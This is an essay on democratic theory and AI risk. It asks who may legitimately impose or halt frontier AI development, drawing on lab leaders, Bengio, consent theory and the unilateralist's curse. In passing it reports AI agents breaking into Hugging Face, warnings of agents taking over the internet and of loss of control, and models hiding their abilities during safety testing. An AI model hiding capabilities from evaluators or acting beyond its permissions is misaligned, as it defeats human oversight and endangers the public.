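# Who may decide to impose or halt AI risk: the arguments from democratic theory

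## Who decides about AI risk today, and why does Yoshua Bengio object?

AI risk here means the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe for people at large, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Some people make decisions that raise or lower that chance for everyone else, and democratic theorists ask what, if anything, gives them the authority to do so. The question has become practical because a few companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and the heads of those companies now say publicly that the work could end in disaster. Campaigners want governments to halt it by imposing a binding stop or pause through law or treaty. A small number of people could bring about either a disaster or a halt, and either would affect billions.

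In late 2026, AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make most of the decisions. Each lab chooses what to train, how to test it, and whether and when to release it. American public bodies have little say in those choices. In November 2025, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to run safety tests, so the companies largely policed themselves. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, counted 38 states with transparency or safety measures of some kind, but found no federal rules on the safety of the technology. Bills before Congress would let a regulator block a dangerous model, but none had passed by early December 2026. A lab can always stop voluntarily, but it can also resume whenever it likes.

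Whether a decision is good is a separate question from whether the right people made it. In September 2026, Jasper Jackson wrote in the newsletter *Transformer* that OpenAI's decision to scrap a model, Astra 6.1, looked like "a good call", but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. The first judgment depends on how dangerous and how useful the model would have been, and the second on who else had a claim to decide. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision for others, whatever the decision's merits. An elected parliament can have that right and still decide badly. So a lab does not establish its authority by citing its safety record, nor does a campaigner by citing the probability of extinction.

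### What the heads of the labs say

In an interview broadcast on CBS's *60 Minutes* on 16 November 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" and gave his discomfort as a reason for regulation. The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, in the exchange that Rogelberg quotes.

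Some critics saw Amodei's call for regulation as self-serving. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) added in its headline that this was, conveniently, the kind of regulation Anthropic could afford. That same month, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded to an Anthropic warning about AI cyberattacks by accusing the people behind such warnings of wanting "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Amodei's motives matter less to the question of authority than this quarrel suggests. Sincere or not, he is an unelected executive making decisions that he says a few executives should not make, and if he is insincere, he is also trying to steer the law.

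On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which labs improve their models, because work on preventing harm was falling behind. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. He said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Altman's reply began "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). He also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

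Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked who would do the pacing under this agreement and whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Evaluators with employee-like access can find out what a lab is doing, which is valuable, but this does not resolve his objection because access does not give them the power to forbid it.

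The two executives did ask governments to step in. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that on 23 September Amodei told the Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, and Altman said "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both wanted states to set safeguards and prevent any single company or country from controlling the power of AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, understood them to mean that the world could not rely on them to prevent disaster, and he agreed. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or to build new global governance around it. Nine days earlier, *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (PBS News, 2026) had reported that President Trump rejected calls for more oversight.

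The elected government best placed to restrain the American labs has heard the request and declined, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the solution is simply to let elected leaders decide. Its refusal could be a democratic decision to let the labs continue, or merely the absence of any decision by the public. Nothing the executives said shows which it is.

In late November 2026, Amodei gave his most explicit statement on authority. Axios had reported a view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei denied holding that view and said that a constant theme of his essays was "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argued that for a technology this transformative, any legitimate democratic process would begin by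 deciding whether to build it at all, and that Amodei had already made that decision for everyone else.

Lovely argues that the public is left with input only at the company's discretion. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project once convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide its Claude models. Lovely calls such exercises little more than market research, since the company decides what to do with the results. He also finds that Amodei's timelines conflict. When CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would give the technology up to government, he said he would, to "the right combination of governments", but then retreated from "handing over" to some form of joint oversight that would be "the work of years". Yet he has written that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027, so if both estimates hold, democratic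 oversight would come too late to affect the decision it was meant to govern.

Amodei has replies to some of this. He fears that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could, which is why he wants several. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree-like creature who needs a day to say hello, and they are indeed slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he treats the size of the risk as something that builders and the societies governing them can change, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. This is a fair point about risk, but it doesn't answer Lovely's objection, because people can reasonably claim a say in whether to build AI even when how it is built matters enormously. Lovely also overreaches. He is right that nobody voted for this, but his claim that nobody would if given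 the chance is a forecast that needs evidence from opinion polls or actual votes.

### Bengio's objection, 2023 to 2026

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, has made a broader version of this complaint for years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. He has a stake in the debate, having founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a safer form of advanced AI, in 2025. AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that Canada and Germany had awarded it CAN$300 million.

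Bengio (2023) made an early statement of the democratic case in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay from September of that year. He wrote that a few individuals in control of superhuman AI would hold more power than anyone in history, "a blatant contradiction with the very principle of democracy". By democracy he meant that everyone has a voice, and that decentralised power and checks and balances make decisions reflect the views of diverse citizens.

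In the same essay, Bengio also argued that dictators act on one reading of the evidence with more confidence than it deserves. He compared them to machine-learning systems trained by maximum likelihood, which settle on the single explanation that best fits their data. He compared democratic decision-making to Bayesian reasoning, which keeps all the plausible explanations in play and weighs them against each other. The analogy credits most legislatures with more careful reasoning than they show. But if Bengio is correct, giving everyone a voice makes a decision more legitimate and also makes a catastrophic mistake less likely.

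In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, given to US senators in December 2023, Bengio (2023) asked that government be able to stop the development of advanced models, and that developers prove a potentially dangerous system safe before they fully train it, much as a drug company carries the burden of proof for a new medicine. He also argued that a regulator, not a chief executive, should decide whether a powerful model may be released for anyone to download.

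By the autumn of 2026, Bengio could cite incidents as well as arguments. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that take actions on their own, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Bengio told AFP that people must govern AI through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards", and that society needed time to put these in place. A week later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that a small group in a handful of countries was making the decisions, but that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". This is close to what philosophers call the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it.

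On 8 October, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained, and those who had trained on his work, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He urged employees who put safety first to quit because he did not expect sufficient government regulation in time, even with the companies asking for it. This is an odd request from a believer in democracy, since mass resignations would slow the labs without anybody's vote. The natural defence is that engineers who quit decide only about their own labour, which no public has a right to command. He was still warning of the dangers in November, as the title of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* shows.

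### Power, imposed risk and the race

Bengio tends to make three claims in one breath. Each could be true without the others, and they call for different remedies.

One of Bengio's objections is that power is becoming concentrated. This objection would hold even if AI were perfectly safe, because a few people with obedient superhuman systems could rule everyone else, and more obedient systems would make the problem worse.

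Another complaint is that the labs are imposing a risk on people who were never asked. This would be true even if power were not concentrated, since a thousand small firms that could each release something lethal would wrong the public in the same way. Bengio recognized in 2023 that a remedy for one complaint can worsen the other. Licensing reduces the number of people who can handle dangerous systems, and may leave those few with "dangerously excessive power". Releasing models for anyone to download spreads power but, according to his Senate statement, makes terrorist misuse and loss of control more likely. He proposed a network of non-profit labs in several democracies, with public money and multilateral oversight, that would keep much of its defensive research secret. He did not resolve how the public could oversee secret research. In the 2026 speech he called for licensing without repeating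 his warning that it could give a few people too much power.

Bengio's remaining claim is that competition does not excuse the companies. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he told the Council. In his view, the race results from choices, many of them made by the companies themselves. He is plainly right that any one lab is able to stop, since nothing physically prevents Anthropic from stopping tomorrow. But the labs' defence is mostly about the consequences of stopping. Amodei argues in his September essay that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and someone who is free to stop can still doubt that stopping would help. Bengio answers in his letter that no company and neither of the two rival countries, the United States and China, is prepared to build AI safely. If so, there is little point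 in the more scrupulous competitor winning. That answer depends on a judgment about the state of safety research that Amodei does not share. He believes careful building can shrink the risk.

Bengio grants that the chief executives face real constraints from shareholders and competitors. He told the Council not to count on the companies to slow down, which is why he wants an international agreement. Even if this pressure were a sound excuse, it might lessen the executives' blame but would not give them a right to decide for other people.

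### Asking for a vote and for a particular result

Bengio's position contains another tension, because he wants everyone to decide but also wants them to reach a particular decision. In the speech, he calls for a collective agreement under which nobody, whether a firm or a state, builds AI capable of large-scale harm. In his October letter, he adds that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. If a well-informed public weighed a small risk against large medical benefits and chose to go ahead, Bengio would seemingly have to say both that the public had the right to decide and that it was not allowed to accept the risk.

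Bengio goes some way toward reconciling his call for a prohibition with his view that the decision should be democratic. He says the prohibition is something "we must agree collectively", so it would come from treaties and legislation that he advocates but does not impose. It is also conditional, since developers may train and deploy a system if they demonstrate to independent experts that it is safe. Much of his demand is therefore about who bears the burden of proof until a collective decision is made. The present default, under which labs proceed until somebody stops them, is not neutral either. He also expects a democratic process to reach the result he favors. He told the Council that none of its members would choose this threat, and his 2023 argument implies that democratic bodies will weigh the bad scenarios that confident individuals ignore.

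That expectation may be wrong. The United States, a democracy, told the same Council that it did not want a pause. Bengio has not said which should take priority when the procedure and the prohibition conflict.

### The campaigners for a halt

Some of Bengio's allies want to stop development outright, at least for a time. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a temporary halt to the development of more powerful systems. A 2025 statement on superintelligence took the campaign further, and in 2026 several lab employees resigned with public warnings. Nobody elected these people either. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices on AI risk had risen to the top and "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". His complaint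 is about their evidence, but Cooper's question applies to them as much as to Amodei, because a small and unusually worried minority wants to settle the future of a technology for everyone. The campaigners can answer that signing a letter binds no one, whereas training a model exposes everyone to whatever it does, and that petitioning governments is an ordinary part of democratic politics. This is a good defence of campaigning but a weaker defence of the halt itself, which would bind people who never signed anything. They include patients who might die waiting for treatments that AI could have found sooner, much as Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

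## Does everyone exposed to AI risk have a right to a say or a veto?

The all-affected principle, which Bengio echoed at the Security Council, goes back to Roman law, where Justinian's legal code required everyone to approve whatever affected everyone alike. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* (2024) opens with a case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get milder weather and others get worse storms. Texas doesn't mind and Washington barely notices. Even if American voters had backed him, the people harmed abroad would have had no democratic way to object, and in the novel one country sends soldiers instead. A frontier lab is in much the same position as the billionaire, except that the risk it takes could also kill the people who expected to gain from it.

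The usual reason for the all-affected principle is that the interests of people without a say tend to be neglected. Anna Stilz argues in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* that a vote does not always protect them. Suppose Peruvian factories pollute the air over Bolivia and the two countries settle the matter in a joint ballot. Thirty million Peruvians who care about their jobs can outvote ten million Bolivians, who might do better with an international commission that hears complaints. Extinction differs from pollution because a careless majority would die along with the minority, but voters could still fail to protect themselves if they did not understand the danger.

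### Who belongs to the group

The all-affected principle is hard to limit. In a 2007 article, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that it has to cover everyone a decision might possibly affect. Actual effects can't determine in advance who should take part, because they depend on what is decided, which depends partly on who takes part. But almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so nearly everyone would get a vote on nearly everything. Goodin accepted this and, according to Fung and Gray, would have people vote through representatives. Robert Dahl, whom many scholars credit with the modern principle, thought it was probably the best general rule of inclusion available, but he worried about a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should vote in US elections.

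Goodin's conclusion looks absurd for a school budget but fits extinction rather well, because extinction would kill everyone and leave no borderline cases. With smaller harms, people can again dispute who is affected. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies the same democratic reasoning to systems that shape loans, university admissions and the political content people see, and these systems affect some people far more than others.

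One way to handle such differences is to give people a say in proportion to their stake, which Angell and Huseby discuss in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (2020). In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model* (2007), Torbjörn Tännsjö suggests measuring a person's stake as the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes for them. If extinction is a possible outcome, everyone's stake is enormous. A twenty-year-old has more years to lose than a ninety-year-old, and a patient whose only hope is a drug not yet invented also has a great deal at stake. Nobody has a workable way to weight votes by stake, and equal votes seem a fair approximation.

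The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which holds that governments owe a say to the people they command. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* calls the two principles the front-runners among accounts of who should have a say, and Fung and Gray trace the all-subjected idea to Locke and Rousseau. Under this principle, a Bolivian whom an American lab might kill gets no say over what the lab builds, because she is subject neither to its orders nor to American law. But a halt is a law, so those it binds, including the labs, would be entitled to a say in it.

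American citizens live under the laws that let the labs operate, so they at least have a claim to change those laws, but this leaves out most of the people at risk. A defender of the principle could count being at a lab's mercy as a kind of subjection, but then it would cover nearly everyone whom the lab affects and would hardly differ from the principle that includes everyone affected. Song, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, would keep the state as the boundary because both principles neglect the conditions democracy needs. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither principle satisfactory, because theorists also have to settle where a decision applies and which issues belong on the agenda. These are fair criticisms of a plan for world government, but they do less to explain why someone whom a foreign company might kill has no standing to object.

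### Nozick's suitors

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the all-affected principle with an example that Stilz quotes. Four men propose marriage to a woman. Her answer will greatly affect all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Stilz adds that giving the men a smaller, weighted vote would be no better. She applies the same point to institutions such as Harvard, which rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016. Those applicants had no right to help set its admissions policy. Some decisions are for one person or institution to make, within limits set by justice, however much they affect others.

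The rejected suitor, however, loses nothing he had a claim to, while a person killed by an AI system loses her life. Nozick's example supports the labs' position only if they have a right to expose others to a chance of death, which their critics deny. Nozick saw this difficulty himself, and Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, quotes him asking how small the probability of a rights-violating harm has to be before imposing that risk no longer violates the right.

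Nozick's marriage example fits a lab that stops voluntarily better than it fits a legal halt. A patient hoping for an AI-designed cure has no more claim on the researchers' labour than a suitor has on the woman's hand. A legal halt is more like a law against the marriage, because it forbids willing researchers from helping willing patients. Joseph Carens points out in *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024) that when Nozick wrote, American law would not have let the woman marry another woman.

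A halt to AI needs to be justified to the people who would lose by it, and there could be many of them. In *Should GPT exist?*, written in 2023 while he was working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, sure that they were saving the world. Aaronson thinks they pushed it towards fossil fuels and helped to cause the climate crisis. However much blame they deserve, stopping a technology can harm people whom nobody consulted. The all-affected principle therefore gives a hearing to people who want AI's benefits as well as to those who fear AI. Anyone who invokes the principle against the labs must accept that the people affected might want the labs to continue.

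### Future people

Tännsjö sets out an argument against the principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it: our decisions affect future people, who cannot take part because they do not exist yet, so the principle is wrong or at best utopian. Some theorists would reserve seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. Tännsjö objects that nobody could hold these representatives to account, because their constituents would not exist yet.

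His own solution is to deny that political decisions affect distant generations at all. A large change of policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations no one alive would have existed under the other policy. A woman born into a world of badly stored nuclear waste owes her existence to the decision to store it badly. If her life is worth living, the decision has not made her worse off, since she would otherwise never have been born. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. People who never come to exist are not affected either, and extinction is the extreme case because it would leave no future people who could have a complaint.

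Tännsjö doesn't conclude that extinction would be acceptable, because he thinks an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. He also thinks that in decisions about the distant future, voters should look for the morally right answer instead of adding up interests. This saves the principle, but if the most important consideration in a decision may be nobody's interest, consulting everyone whose interests are at stake doesn't guarantee that anyone will speak for it.

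His argument also leaves a more familiar gap, which is that children alive today cannot vote, though they would lose more years of life than anyone else. He also does not deny that decisions affect people who will be born in the near future whatever is decided.

### The taxi and the bridge

Some critics of the AI labs think each of us is owed more than a say, which is only a share in a decision, because the labs are gambling with our lives. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You say no. Häggström lists three differences between this case and that of Sam Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's GPT-5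 model. Nobody knows the probability of disaster from a new model, the possible gain and loss are both vastly larger, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people at risk. Häggström thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that month without a catastrophe, but that doesn't settle whether the release was right. Hansson imagines an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced, knowing that it has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. Even if the bridge holds, most people would say she acted wrongly.

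Häggström considers whether even a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone would be acceptable. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Counting the 10^16 people who might one day live, an estimate he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, raises the figure to 10 billion. But he declines to call the risk forbidden on this basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses leads to notorious paradoxes. Hansson gives another reason for caution about relying on expected deaths. They are a good guide to seat-belt laws, because over thousands of accidents roughly the predicted number of people die. A threat to all human life either happens or doesn't, so it can't average out in this way.

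Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, the cumulative risk over 35 releases would be 1 − 0.98^35, or about 51%. To keep the total within 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

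Real releases are not independent, since a run of harmless models may tell us something about the next one, and the danger may come mainly from the first model able to take over. But the correction is fair to Aaronson, who was judging a whole bargain. He was also stating his own tolerance for risk, and those of eight billion other people will vary. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what risk a single planner should accept on everyone's behalf when AI will either kill everybody at once or bring rapid growth. Faster growth raises the acceptable risk, but on some assumptions about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the planner should accept almost none. Because the result is so sensitive to these assumptions, the calculation is a poor substitute for asking people what risk they would accept.

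Häggström puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages and says that developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a model. He thinks their tests cannot show this, partly because a capable model might hide its abilities during testing.

### If everyone could refuse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that in medicine, a single patient with no expertise can veto a treatment that many doctors recommend. Häggström finds it plausible at first that Altman likewise needs his permission to expose him to AI risk.

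Hansson notes that if each of us could veto any risk from others, you could stop me driving in your town, I could stop you heating your house with coal, and we would end up in "a society of stalemates". Giving everyone a veto over a large engineering project amounts to forbidding it. But Häggström reports that Hansson also denies that a procedure deserves to be called informed consent if people have no right to opt out.

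One could limit the veto to catastrophic risks, excluding those from cars and coal. That would avoid most of the stalemates, but it would require a threshold for how probable a catastrophe must be, and Hansson argues that theories of rights supply no principled one. AI would still produce a stalemate if both sides held vetoes, because a healthy person could refuse the risk of building it and a dying patient could refuse the risk of a halt. Whichever policy was already in force would then stay in place by default.

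Using a lab's products is not consent to AI risk, though a lab might argue that it is. Aaronson notes that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT by February 2023, and asks by what right anyone would take it away from them. Those sign-ups are good evidence that people value the product, and they count against a careless ban. But someone who opens a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet has agreed, at most, to the chance of a wrong answer. Nobody has asked her about the more powerful model that her subscription helps to fund. Cancelling would not make her any safer, and her neighbour who never signed up faces the same danger.

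Häggström accepts that the medical model does not suit projects on this scale, but says the labs still need "democratically legitimate collective consent", by whatever procedure. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and says we have had none. A majority that votes to accept the risk authorises it on behalf of people who voted against it and have not consented, much as majorities do when they raise a speed limit.

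A majority cannot authorise everything. Stilz argues that a democratic decision loses its authority if it overrides basic rights, and Carens argues that some options should be ruled out even if the people affected would agree to them. A majority that accepted AI risk would at least share the risk, which makes its decision more respectable than a vote to sacrifice a minority. If everyone exposed could take part, I see no strong objection to a majority authorising a very small risk for very large benefits.

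A majority vote is harder to accept as justification for imposing a large risk than a small one. Häggström reports that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25%. One round of Russian roulette carries about a 17% risk of death, and few people think a majority has the right to make dissenters play it for the sake of economic growth.

### What each person could reasonably reject

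Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, replace actual consent with a test. An act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) explains two restrictions on this test. People may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints from millions of people never add up to a large one. And nobody can reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Under these restrictions, it is wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort.

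Contractualists disagree about when it is permissible to impose risk. In one of Endörfer's cases, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. "Ex ante" contractualists allow air travel because each person's risk, judged beforehand, is tiny. "Ex post" contractualists reply that some people, about ten on these figures, will almost certainly be hit. They don't discount the injury for being unlikely, and they forbid the flights unless there is some remedy such as compensation.

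This disagreement largely disappears in the case of extinction. A 1% risk of extinction means a 1% chance that everyone is killed and a 99% chance that nobody is. Because it is not nearly certain that anyone will die, there is no victim whose complaint could count in full. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, considers a similar case in which forty million Californians each face an independent one-in-forty-million chance of being shot. The chance that at least one dies is 63%, and he argues that ex post contractualists should discount the worst-off person's complaint accordingly. By that reasoning, both camps should accept that a 1% extinction risk gives each person a complaint against a 1% chance of death.

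This test is surprisingly lenient towards small risks. If the risk is one in a million, each person's complaint is no stronger than their complaint against the traffic risks we already accept. The test does not add complaints together, so Häggström's 8,000 expected deaths don't count. Neither does the loss of humanity's future, except for what it means to each person now alive. This looks like a defect in the test when the risk is extinction.

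If the extinction risk is 2% or more, a healthy person has a serious complaint against imposing it, but a dying patient may have a serious complaint against a halt. Suppose that uninterrupted AI development would give him a 30% chance of a cure he would otherwise miss. His complaint then outweighs hers, and because contractualists compare complaints individually, the billions of people in her position don't strengthen her case. Contractualists can resist this conclusion by giving more weight to imposing a danger than to failing to rescue someone. They can also argue that if narrower medical AI or slower development would give the patient nearly the same chance, he cannot reasonably insist on the extinction risk. The test could therefore permit a tiny extinction risk with broad benefits, but it is unlikely to permit one of several percent while there are safer ways to get those benefits.

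Endörfer quotes Rahul Kumar's view that commercial aviation is permissible if operators take due care and anyone they injure can claim compensation. The compensation condition could not be met if AI caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim compensation or pay it.

Hansson's own test is whether a risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. He argues that letting benefits to some people justify risks to others would permit exploitation, while requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed would stop all traffic. Driving can pass his test because drivers endanger one another and all of them get to drive. AI labs endanger the rest of us, but we cannot expose them to any comparable risk. They would have to justify the risk to each person they endanger, including a subsistence farmer who has never used a chatbot. Future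 cures and cheaper food could count in their favour if she had good reason to expect a fair share, but no lab can yet promise her one.

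## What does the unilateralist's curse imply for AI labs and for activists?

We can object to letting one company decide for everyone without appealing to anybody's rights. Even if the people running every lab cared only about the common good, the labs together would build harmful systems too often if each could go ahead without the others' agreement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this effect and explained why it happens.

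"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" contains no AI examples. In one of its cases, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and releases them. In a real case, many Australian landowners could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 one of them, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

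### How good intentions go wrong

In the model, N agents are each considering the same act. Each wants to do it only if its true value, V*, is positive, but nobody knows V*. Each agent's estimate is V* plus an independent error with mean zero. When V* is negative, the chance that a given agent wrongly estimates it to be positive is p = 1 − F(−V*), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

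Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and each agent estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An agent deciding alone goes ahead only if her error is larger than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five agents, at least one goes ahead 58% of the time, and with ten, 82%. No agent is selfish or biased, and each judges correctly 84% of the time. The group does badly because its most optimistic member decides, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

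Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. If the average bidder values an oil field about correctly, the winner has probably overpaid. A majority vote avoids this because it follows the middle estimate instead of the highest. In the example, a majority of five agents makes the wrong choice only about 3% of the time.

The curse is strong only when people's errors are large compared with what is at stake. If the act's true value were −3, at least one of five agents would go ahead less than 1% of the time, because hardly anyone would misjudge an act so clearly bad. AI risk is much harder to judge, and well-informed people's estimates of it range from negligible to nearly certain.

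The same reasoning applies to people who can block an act. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr stays there. Bostrom and colleagues describe such cases as formally equivalent to the original problem with the sign reversed. If an act has a true value of +1 and any one of five agents can block it, at least one will wrongly block it 58% of the time. The table applies the paper's assumptions to four ways of combining five people's judgments.

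| Rule for five agents | Harmful act (−1) goes ahead | Beneficial act (+1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| Three must agree | 3% | 3% |
| Four must agree | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

### The principle of conformity

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes the principle of conformity as a remedy. Under this principle, people who can act or block alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to offset the extra unilateral decisions the curse would otherwise cause. The paper describes three ways to comply.

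The simplest remedy is collective deliberation, where the agents pool their evidence before anyone acts. If the five agents averaged their estimates, they would wrongly go ahead only about 1% of the time. But people often still disagree after hearing the same facts, and some facts are dangerous to share, such as how to make HIV spread through the air.

Agents who cannot talk to each other can adjust their own estimates. A shrewd bidder for an oil field asks what it is worth if everyone else has bid less. Similarly, someone inclined to act can ask how good the act is likely to be if she is the only one who favours it. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives an example in which the values of possible acts vary around zero. There, two agents should each act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four agents only when it exceeds 1. At that higher threshold,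 four agents would take the harmful act about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and would still take the beneficial one 94% of the time. The paper expresses doubt that many people could do this calculation for real decisions, where values can rarely be put as single numbers.

Agents can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that only the tallest agent may act would reduce the error rate from 58% to 16%. Agents could more sensibly follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, where a vote is impossible, act only if they think a majority would approve. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where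 they agreed on guidelines.

### One builder is enough

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, for poorly regulated activities and for new technologies, and that future AI fits all three. Nick Bostrom similarly concluded in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if enough competitors are close to the state of the art, at least one will probably be willing to build superintelligent AI without adequate safeguards.

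Neither paper applies the model to today's labs, but it has several consequences for them. If any one lab can build a system that endangers everyone, the other labs' caution can't prevent the harm. A lab that wants to train a model its peers consider too dangerous should therefore count their restraint as evidence against its own judgment.

A vote among the labs would help less than the table suggests. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to act only because they once judged the act a bad idea. Researchers who thought it wrong to build advanced AI mostly did not found AI labs, so a vote among the labs would leave most of them out. Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason to exclude some of those who can act. If four countries agree to abide by a vote on geoengineering and a fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result, it seems unfair to let the fifth country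 vote. The same would apply to a lab that joined a vote on pausing but planned to ignore the result if it lost.

Much of the danger from labs comes from competition rather than honest misjudgment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among the people building AI that no lab could risk slowing down alone. That September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going responsibly at full speed for much longer. In the 2016 model, an agent stops if it thinks that continuing would do more harm than good. A lab that continues despite its own pessimism is responding to competition, which the model leaves out.

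*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models AI development as a race in which each team will skimp on safety to finish first. The danger can grow with the number of teams and the hostility between them. Racing and the unilateralist's curse can call for opposite remedies. Well-meaning agents make fewer mistakes when they share what they know, but Bostrom notes that teams in the racing model take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. A binding rule could help with both problems, because it would restrain reckless competitors as well as mistaken optimists.

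The 2016 paper also assumes that an act has the same value whoever does it, but labs deny this when they argue that AI will be safer in their hands than in a rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between developers who think this way. A developer that believes itself safer than its rival is more willing to move first the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. The paper presents this as the unilateralist's curse, but it is nearly the reverse, since in the original the agent who worries least acts. Labs can still make such a race worse by honestly misjudging how careful they are. If five labs each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and the lab that most overrates its own care has the strongest reason to hurry.

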